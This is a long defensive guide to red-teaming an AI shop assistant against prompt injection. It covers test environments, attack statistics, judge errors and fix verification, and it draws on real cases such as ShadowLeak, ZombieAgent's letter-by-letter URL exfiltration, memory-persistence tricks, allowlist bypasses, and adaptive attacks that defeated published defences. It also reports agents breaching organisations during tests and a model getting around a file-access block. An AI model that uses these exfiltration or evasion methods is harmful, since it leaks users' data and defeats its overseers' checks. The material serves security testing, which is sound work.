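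Some testers replace the tools with mock versions that record each call without carrying it out. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated red-teaming program from Microsoft that uses mock tools and planted marker values to observe unsafe actions without causing harm. A mock refund tool can show that the model tried to pay a thief, but not whether the payment company would have refused the payment. The shop therefore also needs some tests with the real refund software connected to a test account that holds no money.

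The environment should block all outbound traffic except to a short list of addresses, because a model under test can attack real systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The same month, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

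The shop's assistant has no hacking tools, but one wrong setting could make it email a malicious test message to a real customer. Before the first attack, testers should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and through every tool that can send anything. The server that receives "stolen" data should also be inside the blocked network. A rented model needs one exception to the block because the assistant has to contact the AI company. Testers should check that nothing else can use that route.

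A test copy will always differ from the live system, in part because few people use it. Abbas and colleagues note that a system near the limit of its capacity may shorten the model's input, retrieve fewer documents or switch off a verification step. In the shop, heavy traffic also brings the smaller model into use. A quiet test copy could therefore be safer than the live assistant in the week before Christmas, unless testers create heavy traffic.

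After the release, the shop compares the fingerprints of the live settings with those of the version the testers attacked. If they differ, for example because a token has wider permissions, some of the test results may not apply to the live version. The testers then repeat a few attacks that would do no harm even if they worked. They might try to get a small refund for a test customer whose card belongs to the shop, or send the mailbox an email telling the assistant to look up an invented order. The rules of engagement have to cover these live tests separately, and someone who can switch off the assistant should be available while they run.

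### Periodic and continuous testing

Penetration testers traditionally attack a system for a week or two each year and after significant changes. An AI system may change every few days, and attackers keep working between tests. Dehghantanha argues that attackers already use language models to find jailbreaks and ways to misuse tools, so defenders need automated red teaming built into their release process.

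OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a system. Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and it has an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to attack this agent, rewarding the model for successful prompt injections. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacker can revise the injection several times before producing a final version.

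In one attack the program found, a malicious email contains instructions for the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email while working on it and resigns on the user's behalf. OpenAI reports that the program found attacks that take tens or even hundreds of steps, as well as strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. The company trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

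This is good evidence that automated attackers can find things people miss, but it comes from the company that sells the product. OpenAI gives no figures for how many attacks the program found, how much effort went into the human campaign, or how far the attack success rate fell after the update. OpenAI also had access to the agent's private reasoning, which the shop wouldn't have with a rented model. And because OpenAI trained the agent against this attacker, the agent's resistance to it would be weak evidence of resistance to others.

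In the study by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 people took part in an online competition and succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Two consultants working for ten days won't match a group of that size. The researchers consider people the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence, but add that large-scale human testing is expensive and that some people are much better at it than others.

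The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nasr and colleagues mostly compared human attackers to fixed attacks and to existing automated attacks, which they call slow and often weaker than experts. Their own automated attacks also broke most of the defences. OpenAI put far more computing power into its program than most businesses could.

A business without OpenAI's resources can still automate part of the search. In the program that Zhang and colleagues describe, one model writes an attack, the target responds, and the response goes to another model, whose judgment guides the next attack. The program found more failures than replaying the original prompts for every target where they could compare the two methods. Because the program is designed to concentrate on weak spots, its failure rate doesn't estimate how often customers would encounter failures.

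An automated search also depends on its judge. Zhang and colleagues found that independent models usually agreed on whether an attack had succeeded, but agreed less on how serious it was. They also found that different pairs of attacker and judge led the search to different weaknesses. If nobody tells the judge that a ticket must not misstate a manager's approval, it may record a forged approval as normal behaviour. A human tester who knows how shops work might notice that staff pay any refund that has an approval note, and build an attack around that habit. Human testers can also attack the login page and the servers, which a program that writes prompts won't test.

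It makes sense for most owners to automate the tests they need to repeat and pay people to test what is new. The shop can replay stored attacks with every release and run an automated search for attacks over a weekend when it changes the model. It should hire testers when a change gives strangers a new way to reach money or private data, and by its own fixed deadline even if nothing significant has changed.

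ETSI recommends, but doesn't require, independent security testers with technical skills relevant to the AI system. Independence adds little to a nightly replay, where software compares the results with a threshold set in advance. It matters much more when someone has to choose which attacks to try or decide whether a strange result counts as a penetration. The developers who wrote the refund tool will tend to test the misuse they already thought of, and a release team with a deadline has a reason to call a borderline result harmless. Outside testers should get the version record and the threat model at the start, but letting them attack for a day or two before they see the regression suite helps keep the old attacks from shaping their first ideas.

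## How much evidence a test result gives

Suppose a tester sends the shop's mailbox an email with hidden instructions to refund an order, and the assistant ignores them. The tester sends the same email again, with the system unchanged, and this time the assistant pays the refund. The model picks each token partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions.

When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks, they included the model that each attack had originally broken, and many of the attacks failed on it. Up to half of the attacks known to work on the Claude and GPT models failed when repeated, about the same share as for weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

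The failures in the competition are uncertain too. The researchers could evaluate each attack only once per model, and they warn that this may make the results unreliable. Some attacks they counted as failures would probably have worked on another try.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar effect for harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. Models rarely complied on a single try, but the reported success rate was much higher when each request was repeated 100 times. The researchers used the standard randomness setting. Testers could lower it to get more repeatable results, but then they would be testing a setting that customers don't use.

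### The chance of missing an attack

Let *p* be the probability that an attack works on one try, so that it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the probability that all *n* of them fail is:

P(no success in *n* tries) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

An email that works 2% of the time will fail 50 times in a row with probability 0.98^50, or 36%. More than a third of testers who tried it 50 times would report that it doesn't work. A tester needs 149 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, because 0.98^*n* falls to 0.05 at *n* = log 0.05 ÷ log 0.98 = 148.3.

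Attackers can often try more times than testers. An email that works 0.5% of the time has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries (1 − 0.995^1,000). A tester who sent it 50 times would have a 78% chance of seeing no successes.

The shop should therefore decide how rare a success it needs to detect before choosing the number of tries. To have a 95% chance of detecting an attack that works 0.5% of the time, the shop needs 598 tries, which is easy for a program but impractical for a person typing emails.

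### What zero successes rules out

In practice, the tester doesn't know *p* and has only the result. If no attack worked in *n* tries, the tester can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a probability below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

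The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. With zero successes in 100 tries, the upper bound is about 3%.

| Tries, all failed | Chance of missing a 2% attack | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 50 | 36% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 13% | 3.0% |
| 149 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
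| 300 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The first row shows that one failed attack is weak evidence, because it is compatible with an attack that works almost every time. Even after 100 failed attempts, an email could still work 30 times in 1,000. The 3% bound means that if the true rate were higher than 3%, 100 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3%, which would depend on what the tester believed beforehand.

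Combining tries from different attack paths can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose testers make 100 tries on each of the shop's 24 paths and all 2,400 fail. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.125% on the average success rate across all the paths. The bound for any single path is still 3%, because each path had only 100 tries. If attacks on one path worked 3% of the time and attacks on the other 23 never worked, the average would be exactly 0.125%.

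Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). If those scenarios were a random sample of the tasks people give a browser agent, the upper bound on successful attacks would be 2.3% of tasks. This bound would apply only to attackers about as skilled as the ones Anthropic used.

A clean result may also not carry over to another setting. According to VentureBeat, the older Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, for an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded.

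### What the formulas assume

Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, but published results show that this can be wrong. In *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, The Decoder reports how often strong attacks succeeded against that model within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

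| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if every try had a 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The likely explanation is that 4.7% is an average over attacks that work quickly and attacks that almost never work, however often the attacker repeats them.

This affects how a tester should divide a fixed number of tries. Suppose the tester has 20 malicious emails, of which one works 40% of the time and the other 19 never work. The average success rate is 2%. If the tester picks one email at random and sends it 60 times, there is a 95% chance that it is useless and the test finds nothing. Sending each of the 20 emails three times also takes 60 tries, but the chance of finding nothing falls to 0.6^3, or 22%. Testers looking for a weakness usually do better to try many different attacks, then repeat a promising one to measure how often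 it works.

Slightly reworded copies of one email add little variety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, points out that near-duplicates, independently generated attacks and adaptive attacks produce different success curves. It recommends choosing the number of attempts before the test, because a tester who chooses afterwards can stop wherever the result looks best. It also recommends reporting both the success rate per attempt and the cumulative rate, with confidence intervals, and stating what the testers did when an attack succeeded early.

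The success rate can also rise during a test as attackers learn. In the Gray Swan competition, the number of successful attacks on most models grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models it began to grow faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think participants may have discovered an effective strategy and reused it. An upper bound on the success rate calculated from the earlier attempts would not have accounted for this increase.

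The formulas do not account for attacks that nobody tried. One participant contributed all 63 successful attacks that used the competition's most widely effective template. If that person had not entered, the other 463 participants might have found something similar, or the researchers might have published without knowing about the template. Repeating the other attacks any number of times would not have revealed it.

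### Comparing two versions

Running the same attacks on the old and new versions gives a *paired* comparison, with two results for each attack. Suppose testers run 400 different attacks once on each model:

| | Works on the new model | Fails on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| **Works on the old model** | 12 | 8 |
| **Fails on the old model** | 20 | 360 |

The success rate rose from 20 in 400 (5%) to 32 in 400 (8%). The 372 attacks with the same result on both models reveal nothing about which is weaker, so the difference comes from the other 28. If *b* attacks work only on the new version, *c* work only on the old one, and there are *N* attacks in total, the difference and its approximate 95% interval are:

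difference = (*b* − *c*)/*N*

interval = difference ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*)/*N*

The difference here is 12/400, or 3 percentage points, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.6 points. The new model is probably easier to attack, though the increase could be very small. If the testers had used a separate set of 400 attacks for each model and got the same two rates, the interval would have been −0.4 to 6.4 points, which includes zero. Using the same attacks on both models removes some of the noise because an attack that is hard on one is usually hard on the other.

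The interval is unreliable when few attacks change their result. In that case the tester can treat each changed result as a coin toss. If five attacks work only on the new model and none work only on the old one, the evidence that the new model is worse is at best suggestive, because five tosses all land the same way one time in 16.

If testers run each attack several times, they should calculate its success rate on each version and then compare the two rates. Forty attacks run ten times each on each version give 40 differences. Treating the 400 runs per version as separate attacks would make the confidence interval too narrow.

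Testers also need to rerun the old version rather than rely on its stored results. Every attack in a regression suite succeeded at least once, some of them by luck. The Gray Swan rerun suggests that about half of the stored attacks might fail if repeated on the old model, so the same failure rate on the new model would not show that the upgrade halved the shop's risk.

A confidence interval covers only the effect of chance. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports a rise in jailbreaks from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, based on 15,652 attempts per model, so chance accounts for only about half a percentage point either way. The main doubt is that Fable 5.1 was tested with a stronger attacker model, which may explain the rise, and more attempts with the same two attackers wouldn't resolve that.

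### Errors in judging success

A tester can confirm a refund by checking the payment log. It is harder to decide whether a ticket misstates an approval or whether a reply is harmful, and when there are thousands of attempts, testers usually leave that decision to another model.

The AI4I study measured how much such a judge can overcount successful attacks. During the attacks, Franco used a fast automated scorer to flag apparent successes, which the panel of five judge models then reviewed. In one campaign, the attacker model read Opus 4.8's refusals and rewrote its prompt for up to 12 rounds. The panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes flagged in that campaign. In the other campaigns with a published figure, it confirmed between 29.6% and 93.8%.

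The panel confirmed 333 jailbreaks among 4,346 attempts in that campaign, a success rate of 7.7%. The scorer must have flagged about 2,150 attempts, since the 333 confirmed jailbreaks were 15.5% of those it flagged. Relying on the scorer alone would have given a success rate of about 49%.

Franco explains that a single automated judge tends to reward replies that start out compliant, even if they go on to say nothing harmful. A judge that reads only the first lines would also miss some real jailbreaks. In a small sample of confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the replies began with a refusal or a disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content.

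A second round of judging can remove false alarms but can't recover successes that the first judge missed, because the panel saw only what the scorer had flagged. Missed successes also weaken a clean result. If the shop's judge detects only half of the successful attacks, an attack that works 2% of the time looks like one that works 1% of the time. A tester then needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of recording a success, about twice as many as with a perfect judge.

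Even the ranking of two models can depend on how strict the judges are. Of the attempts the panel reviewed, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% as harmful and GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5%. Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than Opus 4.8 when at least three judges had to agree, but harder when one or two votes were enough. Fable 5 was the hardest to jailbreak under every rule, so that part of the ranking is more reliable.

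A test result depends as much on the definition of success as on the judge. In most Gray Swan scenarios, an attack counted only if the model also hid it from the user. Claude Opus 4.5's published attack success rate was 0.5%, but only about 24% of its harmful actions met the remaining criteria, so it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times the published rate. The higher figure is the relevant one for the shop, because it loses the same amount on a fraudulent refund whether or not the assistant mentions it.

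### Repeated attempts in system cards

When AI companies release a major new model, they usually publish a *system card* that describes how they tested it. Some cards now give the success rate of prompt injection after several attempts as well as after one.

A success rate has to be reported with the number of attempts, because the same attack can produce almost any figure depending on how many times it is tried and how success is counted. An attack that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten tries, and a 0.1% chance of working all ten times. *The Great Pretender* (2026) warns that reported jailbreak rates can drop sharply when researchers count only attacks that work repeatedly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that researchers can make any jailbreak look better by repeating it, since a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance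 of working at least once in 392 tries. For the shop, "at least once" is the right measure, because a thief needs only one successful attempt to get a refund.

In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes these results from the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. They come from a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

| Model | Success on 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
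|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not quoted | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not quoted | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not quoted | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not quoted | 20.8% |

The two Opus models differ by 0.3 percentage points on a single attempt, which an owner might reasonably ignore, but by 3.5 points within 15 attempts.

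Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) says the model is similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it reports. Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances, so matching or beating an older model on every test in one group doesn't show that a new model is at least as secure overall.

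Results for one model also vary greatly with the setting and the attacker. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. In a coding environment, an adaptive attack program from the same company succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, according to VentureBeat, and on 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards turned on. An owner who used the 0.5% figure in a risk assessment for a coding assistant could understate the attack success rate by a factor of 14.

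Developers choose which tests to put in their own cards, so outside measurements are a useful check. Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker, which it says it funds independently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Claude models were close behind Gemini. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* says these were 15 different attacks. The tracker therefore measures resistance to varied attacks and gives weaker evidence about resistance to a single attack repeated many times.

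A gap between 2% and 94% is large enough to guide the choice of a model. A card's figures are much harder to turn into a forecast for the shop, which expects 1,000 malicious emails a month. If each email had an independent 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, at least one would succeed in 86% of months. But this calculation overestimates the risk even at 15 attempts, where it gives 3.0% and the measured rate is 2.0%. For the attacks in the benchmark, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts could lie anywhere between 2% and about 86%, and an attacker who learns from failures could do better. The shop can narrow that range only by attacking its own assistant many more than 15 times.

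## When an exposure counts as closed

Suppose the testers repeat the forged-approval attack 20 times on the shop's new version, it fails every time, and the developers mark the finding as closed. "Closed" could mean only that those 20 uploads failed, or that no upload can put a false approval in a ticket. The difference matters because staff will start to trust tickets again.

### Four meanings of "closed"

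People use "closed" for four different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The reported attack fails | Enough repeats of the original attack on the repaired version to rule out luck |
| Variants of the attack fail | New attacks by someone who knows how the repair works |
| The attack path is gone | Proof that the model can't read the source or can't take the action, whatever it tries |
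| Someone has accepted the remaining risk | A written decision by a person with the authority to bear the loss, with an estimate of that loss and a date to reconsider |

An owner can establish the conditions for closure in any order. If the shop removes the refund tool, attackers can no longer use it to get a refund, so nobody needs to replay the old attacks. An owner can also accept a risk without fixing anything.

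A supplier may close a report of an exposure because it plans no repair, but a customer who uses the product still has to decide whether to accept the risk. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Anthropic's coding assistant to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts when he asked it to summarise a web page. Anthropic told him this was working as designed.

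For payment systems, the PCI Security Standards Council requires a business to correct the exploitable weaknesses a penetration test finds, and then repeat the testing to verify the corrections. A developer's assurance is therefore not enough to close an exposure, and a signed acceptance of the risk probably isn't either. The business sets its priorities by assessing the risk, including how likely an attacker is to exploit the weakness and whether other controls reduce the harm.

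The requirement doesn't state how many times to repeat an attack or whether to try variants. One repeat may be enough for a missing password check, but not for an attack on a language model. The Council also warns that when a penetration test finds nothing, the reason is usually the tester's shortcomings. Everyone hopes a retest of a fix will find nothing, so it is easy to accept that result without asking how hard the tester tried.

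### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

In 2025, OpenAI repaired a flaw in ChatGPT, and a researcher at the security company Radware got around the repair within weeks. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes the original flaw, which affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. The agent could read the web, and users could also connect it to their Gmail accounts.

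The attacker sent the user an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked the agent to research their inbox, it read both that email and a genuine one containing an employee's name and home address. The agent then added those details to a web address on the attacker's server and opened the address. The request came from OpenAI's computers, so the user's employer had no network traffic to inspect.

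Radware's researchers needed several tries to develop the attack. The agent refused to send the data out when the email told it to directly, and when the email presented the transfer as the user's own wish. It sometimes complied when the email named the browsing tool to use, and more often when the email told it to retry after a failure. It complied every time in repeated tests once the email also told it to encode the data first. Radware doesn't report how many tests it ran.

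Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a new rule that let ChatGPT open a web address only exactly as provided. According to the news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, this blocked ShadowLeak because the model could no longer add a name to an address.

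On 18 September, Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), a separate advisory, also called the flaw fixed. Eight days later, Radware's Zvika Babo reported a way around the repair, an attack the company named ZombieAgent. The malicious email now contained a list of complete web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening them one after another. It never altered an address, so it followed the new rule. Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack, and OpenAI repaired the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the report.

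Babo got around a restriction on ChatGPT's memory in a similar way. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, but not from reading memory first and using a connector afterwards. A malicious file could therefore save an instruction in memory telling ChatGPT to look up a particular email at the start of every exchange. ChatGPT also refused to open an attacker's addresses if they came from memory, but in this attack they came from the email.

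### The variant that the first repair would have failed

A tester who replayed the original ShadowLeak email in September would have seen it fail every time. Rewording the email wouldn't have helped, because every version relied on adding data to an address. OpenAI's first repair would therefore have passed the usual retest of a fix.

A tester could find the weakness only by starting from the attacker's goal, which was to get private information out through a web request. The repair stopped the model from writing the information into an address, but the model could still use it to choose which address to open. Two fixed addresses are enough to test for this. The tester plants an invented customer record, asks the agent to open one address if the customer has complained and the other if not, and checks the server's log to see which one it opened. If the agent opens the correct address for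 several such records, private data is getting out.

A choice among *k* addresses can reveal log₂ *k* bits per request. Two addresses can reveal 1 bit, which is a yes or a no. With 37 addresses, one for each letter, each digit and a space, a request can reveal about 5.2 bits, or one character.

Rehberger had already described the trick of using one address per letter in 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. A tester who had searched for known ways around such a rule could have tried it before the repair went live.

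Radware doesn't describe the December repair. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) sets out a rule that would stop an agent from automatically loading newly prepared addresses, though the post doesn't mention Radware's attacks. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations. An agent can automatically load an address that the crawler has already recorded. For any other address, the agent has to try another site or show the user a warning. OpenAI chose this rule over a list of trusted sites partly because a link on a trusted site can redirect to an attacker's site.

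This rule also leaves a gap, because an attacker who owns a large website probably has 36 pages in the index already and can assign a letter or digit to each. OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper, according to Embrace The Red. Rehberger suggests stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would make it harder to spell out words. He still considers the new rule a significant improvement.

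OpenAI claims only that the rule is meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a web address, and it describes the work as continuing engineering rather than a one-time fix. In terms of the four claims, the reported attacks should now fail, some variants may still work, and OpenAI has accepted the remaining risk while it looks for improvements.

A fix can also work but be missing from part of a product. OpenAI introduced a check on web addresses in December 2023, but Rehberger found that the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS didn't use it. When Radware studied ShadowLeak, the check restricted which images ChatGPT could display, but the researchers saw no comparable limit on which pages the agent could open. A retest of a fix should therefore cover every app and tool that could produce the same harm.

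Claude's web tool had a similar weakness. Willison (2026) explains that the tool was restricted to addresses that the user had entered or that came from a web search, but Ayush Paul found that it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. He built a site that led Claude through a series of links, letter by letter, and obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic told him it had already found the problem internally, and then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

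### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

ShadowLeak is a single case, but Nasr and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past all 12 published defences they studied. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Result with fixed attacks | Result with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
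| Prompt wording | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | As low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for those two, up to 98% for RPO |
| Model training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| Separate filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | No figures quoted | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
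| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel reported missing almost no attacks | Every attempt got past Data Sentinel; 76% to 95% for MELON |

A retester should receive a full description of the fix, since a determined attacker may work it out. The defense MELON, for example, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model makes the same tool calls, they must have come from the untrusted text, and MELON raises an alarm. Attackers who didn't know this succeeded in 76% of cases. Once they knew, they wrote attacks that behaved differently in the second run and succeeded in 95%.

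These percentages don't mean that almost any malicious email gets through. One automated attack ran for 32 sessions of five rounds each on every sample, so its rates reflect many attempts. The attack on the filters also received the filter's confidence score after each try, which an outsider usually wouldn't see. The researchers used different benchmarks for different defences and warn against ranking the defences by these figures. They also think filters are worth having, because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

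Models have improved since then, but neither the low rates in recent system cards nor the 2% reported for MetaSecAlign shows what happens when an attacker keeps searching. As Nasr and colleagues point out, failing to break a defence doesn't prove it secure, and the result is informative only if the testers tried as hard as they could.

### Which repairs survive a new model

Suppose a tester gets the shop's assistant to pay a refund by email. The developers could repair this in five ways, which differ in what they can achieve and in how well they last:

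| Repair | Strongest claim it supports | At the next model change |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model or reword the system prompt | Tested variants fail | Test again with new attacks |
| Add a filter | Tested variants fail | Test again, with the filter on and off |
| Limit permissions | The path to the forbidden action is gone | Holds, unless the limit has gaps |
| Require human confirmation | Tested variants fail if reviewers pay attention | The step remains, but test what reviewers see |
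| Remove the connection | The path is gone | Holds until someone restores it |

The effects of training and prompt wording may not carry over to a new model. A filter on incoming email may flag the same messages after a model change, but the new model may follow instructions in some of the messages the filter lets through.

Permission limits that cover every way to take an action work even if an attacker controls the model completely. Google's coding tool Antigravity, for example, blocked access to certain private files by default. In an attack that Willison describes, the Gemini model tried the file-reading tools, was blocked, and then found that it could print a file from the command line. A less capable model might have stopped there. An owner who moves to a more capable model should therefore check for ways around each limit, although a limit without gaps needs no new test.

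Lists of permitted websites are a common type of limit, and they often allow more than their developers intended. Willison's examples include:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could send data to only a short list of sites. One was Anthropic's own service, so an attacker could have the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account.
- The email assistant Superhuman could load images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms. An injection made it submit the contents of private emails to the attacker's form.
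- Salesforce's list contained a web domain that Salesforce had let expire. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data there.

The Salesforce limit failed because of a change in who could register the domain, with no change to the AI system. The shop should check the domains on its own lists regularly, not only when it releases a new version.

Human confirmation remains in place when the model changes, but developers usually exempt actions that seem harmless. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. According to Willison, an attacker could have it send a message containing an external image, which leaked data when the user opened the message. Reviewers also need to see what they are approving. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* explains that ChatGPT either shows the user the information it is about to send to an outsider or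 blocks the transfer. If the shop's confirmation screen instead shows the assistant's own summary, a new model could write a more persuasive summary of a fraudulent refund.

Removing a connection is the most lasting fix, but it also reduces usefulness the most. Claude's web tool can no longer follow links on the pages it opens, and honest users might miss being able to do that. The shop could disconnect the refund tool from any conversation in which the assistant reads strangers' email, and have staff handle those refunds.

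When an attack combines several weaknesses, repairing one may stop it without removing the others. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes such a chain of flaws in Claude. At publication, Anthropic had fixed the prompt injection and was still working on the rest. A different injection might have been able to exploit the remaining flaws, so each weakness in a chain should be recorded as a separate finding and closed separately.

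### How many clean tries a fix retest needs

Suppose the forged-approval attack worked in 2 of 20 tries when the testers found it, or 10%. After the repair, they try it another 20 times and it never works. If the repair did nothing at all, the chance of this result would be:

0.9^20 = 12%

About one in eight useless repairs would therefore pass the retest. The testers need 29 tries to reduce that chance to 5%, and 44 to reduce it to 1%.

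How much the shop should trust a repair that passes its retest also depends on how often its repairs work. Suppose half of them stop an attack completely and half do nothing. Out of 200 repairs, the 100 that work will pass a retest of 20 tries, and about 12 of the others will pass by luck. A repair that passes then has an 11% chance (12 out of 112) of being useless.

The 10% is also uncertain because it comes from only 20 original tries. The 95% confidence interval for the attack's true success rate runs from about 1% to 32%. If the true rate was 5%, all 20 retests would fail 36% of the time even if the repair did nothing. The testers can address this by running the attack on an unrepaired copy at the same time. If the attack fails on both copies, they have learned nothing about the repair, because something else may have stopped the attack.

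A partial repair is harder to detect. If the repair lowers the attack's success rate from 10% to 2%, all 29 attempts will still fail in 56% of retests, and the shop could easily mistake the improvement for a complete repair.

Testers can save effort by starting with the most reliable version of an attack. Radware's plain version of ShadowLeak worked about half the time, so five failures in a row had about a 3% chance of happening by luck and would have been fairly good evidence that something had changed. Radware's final version had worked every time, so even one failure would have been informative. But replaying either version, however many times, would not have exposed the weakness that ZombieAgent used. Once replays have ruled out luck, it is more useful to try variants.

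Testers also have to decide what counts as one try. Radware's email told the agent to keep trying if a request failed. If each request has a 10% chance of success and the agent makes five, a single email succeeds 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5). The shop should count each email as one try, because an attacker can send one email and leave the retries to the agent.

### The closure record

Retesting might show that the shop's repair is too narrow. The repair labels ticket text that comes from an upload, but the new version also reads the shared mailbox, so a false approval sent by email would reach the ticket without a label. To close the finding, the shop could add an approval field to its ticket system that only a manager's account can fill in, and tell staff to ignore approvals anywhere else.

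The PCI Security Standards Council requires businesses to keep the results of penetration tests and repairs for at least 12 months. An AI system's owner should keep them for as long as the attack path could return. For the forged approval, the record might look like this, with invented results:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | Hidden text in an upload made the assistant file a ticket with a false approval (2 of 20 tries) |
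| Repair | Approval field that only a manager's account can fill in |
| Version tested | Full version record of the new release, including both models |
| Original attack | 0 successes in 44 tries on each model; still worked on an unrepaired copy |
| Variants tried | 15, including emails, images and claims split across two messages |
| Attempts on variants | 300 on each model. None changed the approval field, but 9 on the main model and 14 on the smaller one put a false claim in the ticket's free text |
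| Direct check | The ticket system refused when testers tried to fill in the field using the assistant's account |
| Claims | The path to the approval field is gone. The shop accepts the risk from free text |
| Remaining risk | A busy employee may believe the free text and pay a refund of up to £50 |
| Accepted by | Head of customer service, until 31 March |
| Reopen if | The assistant's ticket account gains permissions, the ticket form changes, the refund limit rises, staff start to act on free text, or the shop adds a model or an untrusted source |

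Some of these changes affect only part of the closure. A new model can't fill in the approval field, so the testers need to repeat only the variants that put false claims in free text. If the ticket account gains permissions, they should start with the direct check. The shop can connect the last entry to its version record, so that the release software reopens the finding when one of the listed settings changes. Somebody still has to watch for changes in what staff do, because no setting records them.
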